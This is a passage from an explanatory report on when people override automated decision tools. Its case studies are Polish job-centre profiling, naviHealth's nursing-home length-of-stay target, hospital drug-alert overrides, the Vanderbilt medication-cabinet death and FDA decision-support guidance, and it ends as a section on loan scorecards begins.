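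According to the EDPS, the local managers who discouraged or banned changes feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The pressure on advisers thus came partly from pressure on their managers, and reassuring the advisers alone would not have removed it. An adviser in such an office faced considerable blame if someone later questioned a change, and a heavy workload made the extra effort harder to take on. The adviser would probably have received no credit for a correct change, and probably no one would have noticed a wrong profile that the computer had assigned. If g and s are both zero, the threshold is (b + c) / b, which is always above 1 when overriding takes any effort. The few advisers who did make changes probably had reasons that did not come from the office.

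Advisers would also have found it hard to justify a change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the Polish system, notes that the law specified only that there would be three profiles with different entitlements. The rules for assigning people to them existed only in the software. An adviser could argue that a result was unfair but could not point to a published rule that the computer had misapplied. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court on the related ground that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use.

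The official rate may not include every departure from the algorithm. An adviser who expected an unhelpful profile could have chosen a different one of the 22 answers during the interview, and the computer would have recorded an ordinary result. Discouraging overrides gives people a reason to use such workarounds, which are harder to check than open overrides.

### naviHealth: a target for staying close to the prediction

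In the United States, many older people get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Some of these plans hire naviHealth to manage patients' care after they leave hospital, including rehabilitation in nursing homes. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Overriding the tool means paying for care beyond the predicted discharge date.

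Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool in 2023 for STAT, a health news outlet, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. naviHealth's care coordinators are nurses, therapists and other clinicians who follow patients through their stay. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, the coordinators' goal in 2022 was to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, naviHealth narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent. Former coordinators told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

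The company applied the 2023 target to a coordinator's patients as a group, so their combined stays could exceed the algorithm's total by no more than 1 per cent. One coordinator had 27 patients when STAT visited, and the algorithm gave one of them 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their total would be 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days among them. A single patient who needed another week would put the group over the target unless others left early. The 2023 target counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital, which would have created some room. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so the fall from 3 per cent to 1 may have been less severe than it appears.

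Even if a tool's predictions were right on average, coordinators would often miss such a target by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coordinator handles 300 patients a year, each predicted to need 17 days, and that actual needs vary independently around that prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days. The total prediction is 5,100 days, and the allowance is 51. But the standard deviation of the total need is about 139 days, so the total would exceed the allowance in roughly 36 years out of 100. To meet the target reliably, a coordinator would have to press for shorter stays than patients needed.

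A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients. The target makes some sense as a check on the whole company, because chance variation largely cancels out over very many patients. But STAT also found it in a document setting out an individual coordinator's goals for the year, and in a presentation that compared coordinators' results against it month by month.

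Former employees also said that managers asked whether staff needed retraining when they repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date. The coordinators STAT interviewed said most of their requests for extensions failed. In 2021, employees complained internally that physician reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, even though staff had clearly marked these patients as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one of these reviewers "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its reviewers to read every document in a case.

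Patients could appeal a denial, and the company might have learned from those appeals where its predictions were too short. But according to the former coordinators, managers responded to an appeal by asking why the patient had not been ready to go home by the predicted date, and treated it as the coordinator's failure to arrange a timely discharge. In the model's terms, coordinators faced little blame for following a wrong prediction, so a successful appeal gave them no reason to override the next prediction.

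Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only one of three former coordinators in the November 2023 article to give her name. She said that naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload, so her case does not show that the company would have dismissed her for missing that target alone.

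The evidence that the target existed is strong, because it comes from the company's own documents and the spokesperson defended the target instead of denying it. The evidence about how managers used it is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, some of whom may have left on bad terms. However, their accounts of retraining, refused requests and close attention to the numbers agree.

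### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool, or encourages employees to use it, to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by patients and their families, describes the procedure. A care coordinator may approve a stay but may not refuse one. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician. Only medical directors issue denials, and according to the company they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the predictions to plan for patients' discharge and to help choose when to review a stay.

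By UnitedHealth's account, denying care is harder than approving it, since an approval needs one person and a denial needs two. That would be a good safeguard for patients, but a length-of-stay target gives coordinators a reason to refer cases instead of approving extra days, because approval uses up the allowance and referral leaves the decision to somebody else. The target could therefore increase the number of cases that reach a physician, even if a physician signs every denial as UnitedHealth says. The company's account also fits poorly with what former coordinators told STAT. They described asking for extensions and being refused, but staff who could approve a stay themselves would not have needed to ask.

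An earlier case suggests that physicians did sometimes use the prediction. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Two days before her insurer issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate while asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that STAT obtained. At the time, she could not dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Her insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth, so the case doesn't prove what its physicians do now.

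The patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the patients argue that it broke this promise by using an algorithm.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay (*Order*, 2026). These should provide much better evidence about the target than interviews with a few former employees. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for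 this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court deferred the question of whether the tool made coverage decisions.

Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients opposed the request as too late.

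HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict in news coverage of the case comes from the complaint and is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than the rest, so 90 per cent is not an estimate of how often the tool, or the denials in general, were wrong. But with so few appeals, most wrong denials would never have come back to the people who made them.

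### Reasons required only for disagreement

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which case or action an immigration caseworker should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents about it through freedom-of-information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to the newspaper, officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accept one only have to click a button and confirm that other Home Office systems are up to date.

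Officials must give a justification for rejecting an IPIC recommendation but not for accepting one. Privacy International argued that this encourages them to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work and said that caseworkers consider each recommendation on its merits. Each account could be true of some officials some of the time. Disagreeing takes more effort, but showing whether that effort puts officials off would require data on how many recommendations they rejected and how many deserved rejection.

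Sometimes someone other than the reviewer has to justify a departure from the machine. In a training document quoted by STAT, naviHealth told coordinators how to answer a nursing home that considered a patient unsafe to discharge. They were to say that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people around the country, and were advised to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The nursing home then had to show that the patient was an exception, although the prediction was only an estimate based on other people. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the document was meant to elicit evidence for a longer stay. It probably did so in some cases, but coordinators do not seem to have had a comparable duty to show that a patient was typical.

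Rules can also require people to give a reason for agreeing with the machine, as California's SB 947 does for dismissals. According to STAT, Medicare's regulator told insurers that from 2024 they could not end this kind of care based only on a predicted length of stay, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. Under such a rule, an employee who wants to follow the prediction has to do the extra work.

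### Whether the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist M. C. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the operator closest to it may absorb the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control over what happened. This can protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

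Elish's argument starts from a gap between control and responsibility. Automation moves many decisions to designers and managers who are far away when something goes wrong, while the operator is present and formally allowed to intervene. Investigators, courts and the public are used to looking for a person who made a mistake, so they find the operator first. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In a passage quoted by the EDPS, she also makes much the same point as Bainbridge about sudden takeovers. Operators may therefore be blamed for failing at a task that the design made unusually hard.

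An experiment by Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, supports part of this. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The human's mistake seems to have drawn attention away from the machine's. A failed override usually involves errors by both, because the machine produced a wrong output and the person did not correct it.

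Some actual cases fit Elish's account better than others. It fits well in Tennessee, where prosecutors charged a nurse who had overridden a medication cabinet and given a patient the wrong drug. It fits the Boeing 737 MAX less well, because much of the blame went to Boeing, although flight 302's crew was also criticised. Lynch said that families screamed at her at naviHealth and that she told them she was only a messenger, but the Minnesota lawsuit names three companies and no individual coordinator. UnitedHealth's defence relies on the physicians who sign the denials to show that a qualified person decided, but does not accuse them of deciding badly.

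The danger Elish describes is therefore real, but it is not a general rule about who gets blamed. Her best examples are accidents that led to major investigations, and she presents them as cautionary tales, so they cannot show how often the nearest person takes the blame. That person seems most likely to be blamed when they made a visible mistake and the system's contribution is hard to see. A large number of victims, several similar failures or leaked company documents can move the blame back to the organisation.

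Her argument seems at first to imply the opposite of what happened in Poland. If operators take the blame for a machine's errors, s is high, which should encourage them to override. In the model, raising s and b together moves the threshold towards one half. The mismatch probably arises because Elish describes what follows a disaster, while an adviser or coordinator thinks about an ordinary working day. A wrong profile or an early discharge may never be noticed, but a supervisor can see every override immediately. A person may therefore follow the machine for years because it is safer, and then take the blame for doing so in the one case that becomes public.

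More blame would not solve this, because fear of both wrong overrides and missed errors will not help a reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones. Blaming reviewers on results alone also punishes good judgement. If a reviewer overrides whenever the chance of an error is 60 per cent, and estimates that chance perfectly, 40 per cent of those overrides will still reverse a correct output. An organisation that wants such overrides has to judge them by what the reviewer could have known at the time.

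### The case for friction

Some friction is justified, because the people who override a system can be biased or corrupt. An official may reject a computer's ranking to help a friend, and a manager may override it more often for applicants who resemble them. Without a written reason, it is hard to tell these overrides from ones based on facts the system lacked. This is one reason lenders limit how far staff may depart from a credit score.

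Poland introduced profiling partly to solve this problem. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the tool, reports that critics had called the previous system opaque. It left a lot to the discretion of front-line staff, and policies differed from region to region. It also led to creaming, which meant favouring better-qualified unemployed people for programmes such as training and subsidised jobs. Supporters of the algorithm presented it as a way to assess people by the same standard throughout the country. If advisers could have changed any profile without giving a reason, they could have continued creaming.

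This is a good reason to record overrides but a poor reason to ban them. Banning them in some job centres but not others brings back the regional differences that the algorithm was supposed to remove. The algorithm was not neutral either if it placed single mothers and people with disabilities in the least helpful profile more often. If officials can never correct it, its bias affects every case, whereas one adviser's favouritism affects only that adviser's clients.

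A reviewer can hide bias by accepting outputs as well as by rejecting them, for example by looking for mitigating facts only when the applicant seems likeable. An organisation that collects reasons only for overrides has no record it can use to detect this, so it also needs to examine some acceptances.

Requiring a reason for every decision would often take too much time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers decide 1,000 cases a month, override 50 of them and need five minutes to write a reason. Explaining the overrides takes about four hours a month, while explaining the other 950 decisions would take another 79. If the organisation instead asks for reasons in a random 5 per cent of accepted cases, the additional work is about four hours. Accepting still takes less effort on average, but a reviewer who accepts an output without reading it may have to explain why.

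The reasons also have to be easy to give. A short list of common reasons, with space for a sentence of explanation, takes less time to complete than a report and lets the organisation count how often people give each reason. Reviewers in a hurry may choose the first item, so somebody has to check a sample of the reasons against the files. Requiring a supervisor's approval is easier to justify when a mistaken override could do serious and permanent harm, and when the supervisor answers quickly and also has to give a reason for refusing.

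## Clinical alerts: overrides that become routine

In many hospitals, a doctor who overrides a drug warning usually has to pick a reason from a short list before the order goes through. Doctors still override most of these warnings.

### From the order to the click

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, develops an infection. The doctor selects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, in the hospital's ordering software. The software checks the order against a table of rules, using the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies, age and test results. One rule covers this pair of drugs, because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding. A pop-up window interrupts the doctor, describes the interaction and offers the option to cancel the order or continue. To continue, the doctor selects a reason from a menu, such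 as "will monitor as recommended", and clicks again. The order then goes to the pharmacy.

Overriding an alert means going ahead with the order, and because the pop-up is a soft limit, this takes only seconds. In *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*, Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues (2024) cite a review of hospital allergy alerts in which 13 of 14 systems let users override the warning if they gave a reason. Users overrode the warnings 97 per cent of the time.

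The override on a clinical alert works whenever a clinician uses it, unlike the trim wheel on the 737 MAX. The danger is that clinicians override correct alerts.

### How many alerts clinicians override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. Later figures are mostly near the top of that range. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that clinicians overrode 95 per cent of about 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reported an override rate of 98.9 per cent for 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, with an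 average of 11 alerts per patient.

Researchers usually judge whether these overrides were right by having pharmacists or doctors review a sample of patients' records. In an early and much-cited example, Nanji and colleagues studied outpatient care between 2009 and 2011 and found that clinicians overrode 52.6 per cent of alerts overall. The table gives the results for six kinds of alert, as Poly and colleagues report them.

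| What the alert concerned | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| A drug that duplicates another | 29% | 82% |
| A drug outside the preferred list | 85% | 57% |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and very few of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

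Other studies also found problems with kidney alerts. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 29.4 per cent of 289 overrides appropriate. Results for drug interaction alerts conflict. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care in the same three years as Nanji's outpatient study, but its reviewers judged 68.2 per cent of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12 per cent in Nanji's. The hospitals in the study with the higher figure had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, but this cannot explain the difference, because it should have made justified overrides rarer.

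The reviewers probably used different standards. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each study developed its own criteria for an acceptable override. If one group accepts "will monitor" as a good reason and another requires proof that the monitoring happened, they can reach very different percentages from similar records. The published percentages are therefore more useful for comparing alerts within one study than for estimating how often doctors in general are wrong.

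Some newer studies rate the alerts themselves. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 per cent) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share for all alerts could well be higher. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found most alerts correct, but many irrelevant to the particular patient. For example, a correct warning about two drugs can be useless to a doctor who has already ordered the blood tests it recommends.

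The inappropriate overrides could be serious. In the primary care study, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. More than a quarter of these put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, about a fifth risked serotonin syndrome (a potentially fatal drug reaction), and a sixth risked damage to the heart. Most of these risks may never have led to an injury.

### Alert fatigue

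Clinicians who get a constant stream of warnings become less sensitive to them, which is known as alert fatigue. According to Abu Esba and colleagues, this can lead clinicians to override an alert out of habit, or after thinking about it briefly and assuming the risk is low because it usually is.

Alerts are so frequent that staff have little time to think about each one. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one large academic health system where pop-ups interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time, or roughly five seconds per alert.

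Poor timing and faulty rules add to the problem. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation plan instead. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appeared before the pharmacists had finished their part of the task, so the doctors could not usefully comply and were sensible to dismiss it.

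*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. Doctors who override 95 per cent of alerts may be tired of them, or 95 per cent of the alerts may be irrelevant. To show that fatigue is the cause, researchers would have to show that the same doctor becomes worse at recognising relevant alerts as irrelevant ones accumulate.

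The kidney study offers indirect evidence of fatigue. Prescribers who had triggered no more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode an average of 70 per cent, while the 40 prescribers who had triggered more overrode 90.5 per cent. But doctors who see many such alerts may have more patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose prescriptions they have already considered carefully. Reviewers rated the most frequent overriders' decisions to override only slightly worse than other prescribers', so differences between their patients may explain much of the gap.

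Clinicians who report no alert fatigue may still not be paying attention to the alerts. Some clinicians interviewed said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

### Reasons that explain little

A stated reason should help a hospital tell a careful override from a careless one, but in the 2023 allergy data, clinicians explained 87 per cent of overrides with one of three phrases that contain nothing about the patient. They chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8 per cent of overrides, "Chart Review: No Action" for 29.1 per cent and "Essential therapy, will take precautions" for 14.8 per cent. The most common phrase also fits poorly, since "interaction" usually means an effect between two drugs, and these alerts concerned allergies.

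Reasons for overriding interaction alerts are similar. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors said they would monitor the patient in 33 per cent of overrides and adjust the dose in 27.1 per cent, and gave no reason in 13 per cent. In the Saudi hospitals, the record contained no reason for 37.7 per cent.

The override reason "Will monitor" is a promise, recorded before the doctor has had a chance to keep it. Doctors select it when they have planned a blood test, but also when they just want to close the window. The hospital could distinguish the two by checking whether anyone ordered the test, but the menu was meant to save that kind of work. "Patient has tolerated this before" is more useful because someone can immediately compare it with earlier prescriptions.

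Menus can work better when the options match the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of these alerts, mostly because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The researchers concluded that the doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical reasons for waiting. Acceptances were less reliable than they looked, because doctors signed only about a third of the pre-filled orders they accepted.

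### The medication cabinet at Vanderbilt

Nurses override machines too. In most US hospitals, they get drugs from a computerised cabinet that normally gives access only to drugs a pharmacist has verified for the patient. An override skips this check so that a nurse does not have to wait for a pharmacist in an emergency.

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was due for a scan and asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. An inspection report reproduced in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203* shows that the order was in the system at 2.47 pm and the pharmacy verified it two minutes later.

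KFF Health News reported from court documents that the nurse RaDonda Vaught typed "VE" into the drug cabinet to find Versed. It did not come up because she needed to search for its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which unlocked a much larger range of drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. According to Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes a weekly column on medical errors, she was talking to a trainee about another task and took the first drug on the list. The patient, Murphey, stopped breathing and died the next day.

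The right drug had been available without an override for ten minutes, so Vaught did not need to skip the pharmacist's check. But the letters she had typed into the cabinet could not bring up anything that would have shown her this.

She also either ignored or did not notice other visible warnings on the cabinet screen and the vial, according to *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, published by the US patient-safety organisation ECRI. She told the inspectors that she had not checked the drug's name or stayed with the patient after the injection.

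Staff at Vanderbilt seem to have used the override routinely. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in the unit, testified that nurses commonly used it because the cabinets were often slow to release drugs (Advisory Board, 2022). The hospital's medication safety officer acknowledged some technical errors with the cabinets that year. Vaught said that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get round the delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*. None of this testimony measures how often staff used overrides, but habitual use would not be unusual. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that many studies had examined unnecessary overrides, and it cites queues and confusion about when staff may override as causes.

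Tennessee's health department decided in October 2018 not to discipline Vaught. Inspectors later recorded that no doctor had ordered vecuronium and that she had used the override to obtain it. She eventually lost her nursing licence. Prosecutors called the override reckless and based the charge of reckless homicide partly on it. Patient Safety Solutions reported that a jury acquitted her of that charge in March 2022 but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, according to Taylor (2023) in *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*.

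The acquittal does not show that the jury considered the override normal, since juries do not give reasons for their verdicts. The jurors may have put more weight on Vaught's later failures to read the vial and watch the patient, which would have been dangerous however she had obtained the drug.

ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* argues that the jury heard too little about the hospital's part in the error. Staff could find a paralysing drug by entering just two letters, they could not search by brand and generic name at the same time, and the override gave them access to a drug that few patients need urgently. These weaknesses were much harder for a jury to see than Vaught's own mistakes, which is the pattern Elish describes.

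Manufacturers have since introduced a search that requires five letters. Daily Nurse expected it to reach most US hospitals, although some older cabinets cannot run it. Three letters would have been enough to distinguish "VER" from "VEC". A nurse interviewed for the article called the longer search a bigger hassle but inherently safer.

### Why the dangerous override looks like the others

A clinician who overrides a machine and sees no harm has some reason to think overriding is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, one override in 500 harms a patient and a doctor overrides five alerts every working day. The chance that a month's 100 overrides will all be harmless is about 82 per cent. If one does cause harm, the doctor may never hear of it, because the patient may fall ill days later under somebody else's care. The doctor therefore learns very little from experience about the rare harmful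 override, and draws the same lesson from a careless override as from a careful one.

A doctor making a dangerous override clicks the same button and picks the same reason as on every other day. In the 2023 data, clinicians overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about life-threatening allergies and 98.9 per cent of alerts about other allergies. Almost 8,000 of these overrides involved life-threatening allergies. Many of them were probably right, because allergy records are often inaccurate, but a supervisor could not find the wrong ones by looking for unusual behaviour.

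Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. At the Saudi health system where Abu Esba and colleagues work, a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert, and the patient was harmed. If each had independently missed one alert in ten, all three would have missed the same alert only once in a thousand. But they saw similar alerts every day and had probably all formed the same habit of bypassing them, so their errors were not independent.

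Hospitals can respond by showing fewer alerts so that doctors notice the rest. In the assessment that found many correct but irrelevant warnings, the hospital had configured some checks to run only when a doctor pressed a button. This avoids interruptions, but a doctor who does not suspect a problem may not press it. Hospitals can instead make dangerous overrides harder to perform than others.

### A trial of a near-hard stop

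Brian Strom and colleagues tested this with the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to usual practice or to an alert that blocked the order. The alert was nearly a hard stop, because clinicians who still wanted the combination had to take extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy.

The trial began in August 2006. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the group with the stop and to 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the other group.

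Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that the university's review board ended the trial early, after six months. Four patients in the group with the stop had needed one of the drugs immediately and got it late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

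Penn Medicine said that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The two accounts may differ only on whether a delay in necessary treatment counts as harm.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the stop changed the response to about 85 of the 194 alerts, with roughly one known delay for every 21 changed responses. Whether the stop was worthwhile depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, which can't be determined from these figures. Clinicians often have alternatives to the antibiotic, so most of the 85 changes may not have harmed the patients. The board had to weigh the delays to four identifiable patients against an unknown number of prevented bleeds.

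The trial is good evidence that a more demanding override changes what clinicians order, because the researchers assigned the alert at random. It also shows that a justified override can fail. The doctors of those four patients had a good reason to combine the drugs, but the extra steps meant to deter mistaken orders also delayed correct ones.

### What later stops add

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define hard stops more broadly than this report does, including alerts that the user can pass only if a third party overrides them. They describe hard stops as increasingly common but potentially problematic.

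*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at three levels of restriction stopped a prescription at one hospital. The results suggest how strongly the level of restriction affects prescribing.

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
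| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital used reminders for some lower-risk problems rather than assigning the levels at random, so doctors may have ignored reminders partly because those problems mattered less. Some of the stopped prescriptions may also have been appropriate. Still, the hospital used the strictest level for fewer than 3 per cent of its alerts, which limits interruptions and the number of patients whose treatment a mistaken stop could delay.

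The Saudi health system was even more selective after the error that all three professionals let through. Its new stop appears only if the patient has a recorded allergy to the exact drug ordered and the record lists a severe symptom, such as swelling of the throat or loss of consciousness. The prescriber must then cancel the order or ask a second prescriber to approve it. If the second prescriber approves, the software orders an emergency kit for treating a severe allergic reaction.

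The task force that designed the stop voted against extending it to related drugs. A patient with a penicillin allergy can usually take many cephalosporins, for example, and blocking them all would push doctors towards less suitable antibiotics. A stop restricted to exact matches will miss some real allergic reactions to related drugs, but doctors should see it rarely enough to notice it.

The emergency kit is sensible because it reduces the harm if both prescribers are wrong. The second signature is less certain to help. A busy colleague who trusts the first prescriber may approve the order without opening the record. An unavailable colleague could cause the kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial. The designers planned to monitor how often second prescribers approve orders, and to have a pharmacist and an allergist judge whether the approvals and cancellations were appropriate.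 They chose a two-year period because severe allergic reactions are rare, and had no results when they described the system in 2024.

### Sepsis alerts and the FDA's guidance

An alert about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can instead put pressure on staff to comply. Sepsis kills quickly, so a hospital may have a protocol that requires blood tests, antibiotics or fluids soon after an alarm. A nurse who thinks the alarm is false then has to justify departing from the protocol, perhaps to a doctor or manager who is not at the bedside. If the patient does have sepsis, the nurse can expect severe blame. In the earlier model, b and c are both high for this alert, whereas a doctor can dismiss a drug pop-up with just a click.

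Following a false alarm can also do harm. A patient with kidney failure, for example, may be unable to get rid of a large volume of fluid given in response to the alarm. If the nurse knows about the condition but the alarm's rule does not account for it, the nurse needs permission to wait and enough information to see why the alarm went off.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the second need in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026. It explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device and therefore outside the FDA's oversight of devices. The software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

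For this review, the FDA recommends providing:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the information it uses, with its relevance and the quality it needs to have;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

In one example from the guidance, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the fourth criterion because it names the medical guidelines it uses, explains how the patient matches them and shows what is missing from the record. A program that ranks antidepressants fails the criterion if it does not provide the full studies or identify those closest to the patient's case.

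The FDA also considers time, reasoning that automation bias increases in urgent situations and that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a time-critical recommendation. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm therefore remains a medical device, even if it explains the basis for the alarm well. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the guidance still does not define when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples cover only the extremes. The agency intends to regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, but not software that uses the same ordinary data to estimate a patient's future risk.

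When the FDA regulates an alarm as a device, it has a say in the alarm's safety and performance. A nurse's authority to disregard the alarm depends instead on the hospital's protocol and on how managers treat people who depart from that protocol.

Drug-interaction and allergy warnings can stay outside device regulation if they meet all four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let doctors review the basis for its warnings. A pop-up with a clear explanation and a link to its source can satisfy this even if doctors rarely read either. At five seconds per alert, few doctors can be reviewing the basis for the warning.

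## Credit decisions: overrides limited by policy

Lenders tend to limit when loan officers can override a credit score. A written policy sets out who may do so and for what reasons, and managers count how often it happens. Doctors have more freedom with drug warnings, which they can usually dismiss with a few clicks, however many they have already dismissed that day.

### Scorecards, cutoffs and two kinds of override

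A scorecard gives a loan applicant points for facts that have predicted repayment, such as a long time in the same job. The total is the credit score, and the lender sets a cutoff, the lowest score at which it will normally lend. Some lenders buy a bureau score, which a credit reference company calculates from the applicant's credit report alone. Others use a custom score, which also draws on details of the applicant and the loan. A custom scorecard typically uses eight to ten variables, according to *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems*, a 2005 article for bank examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

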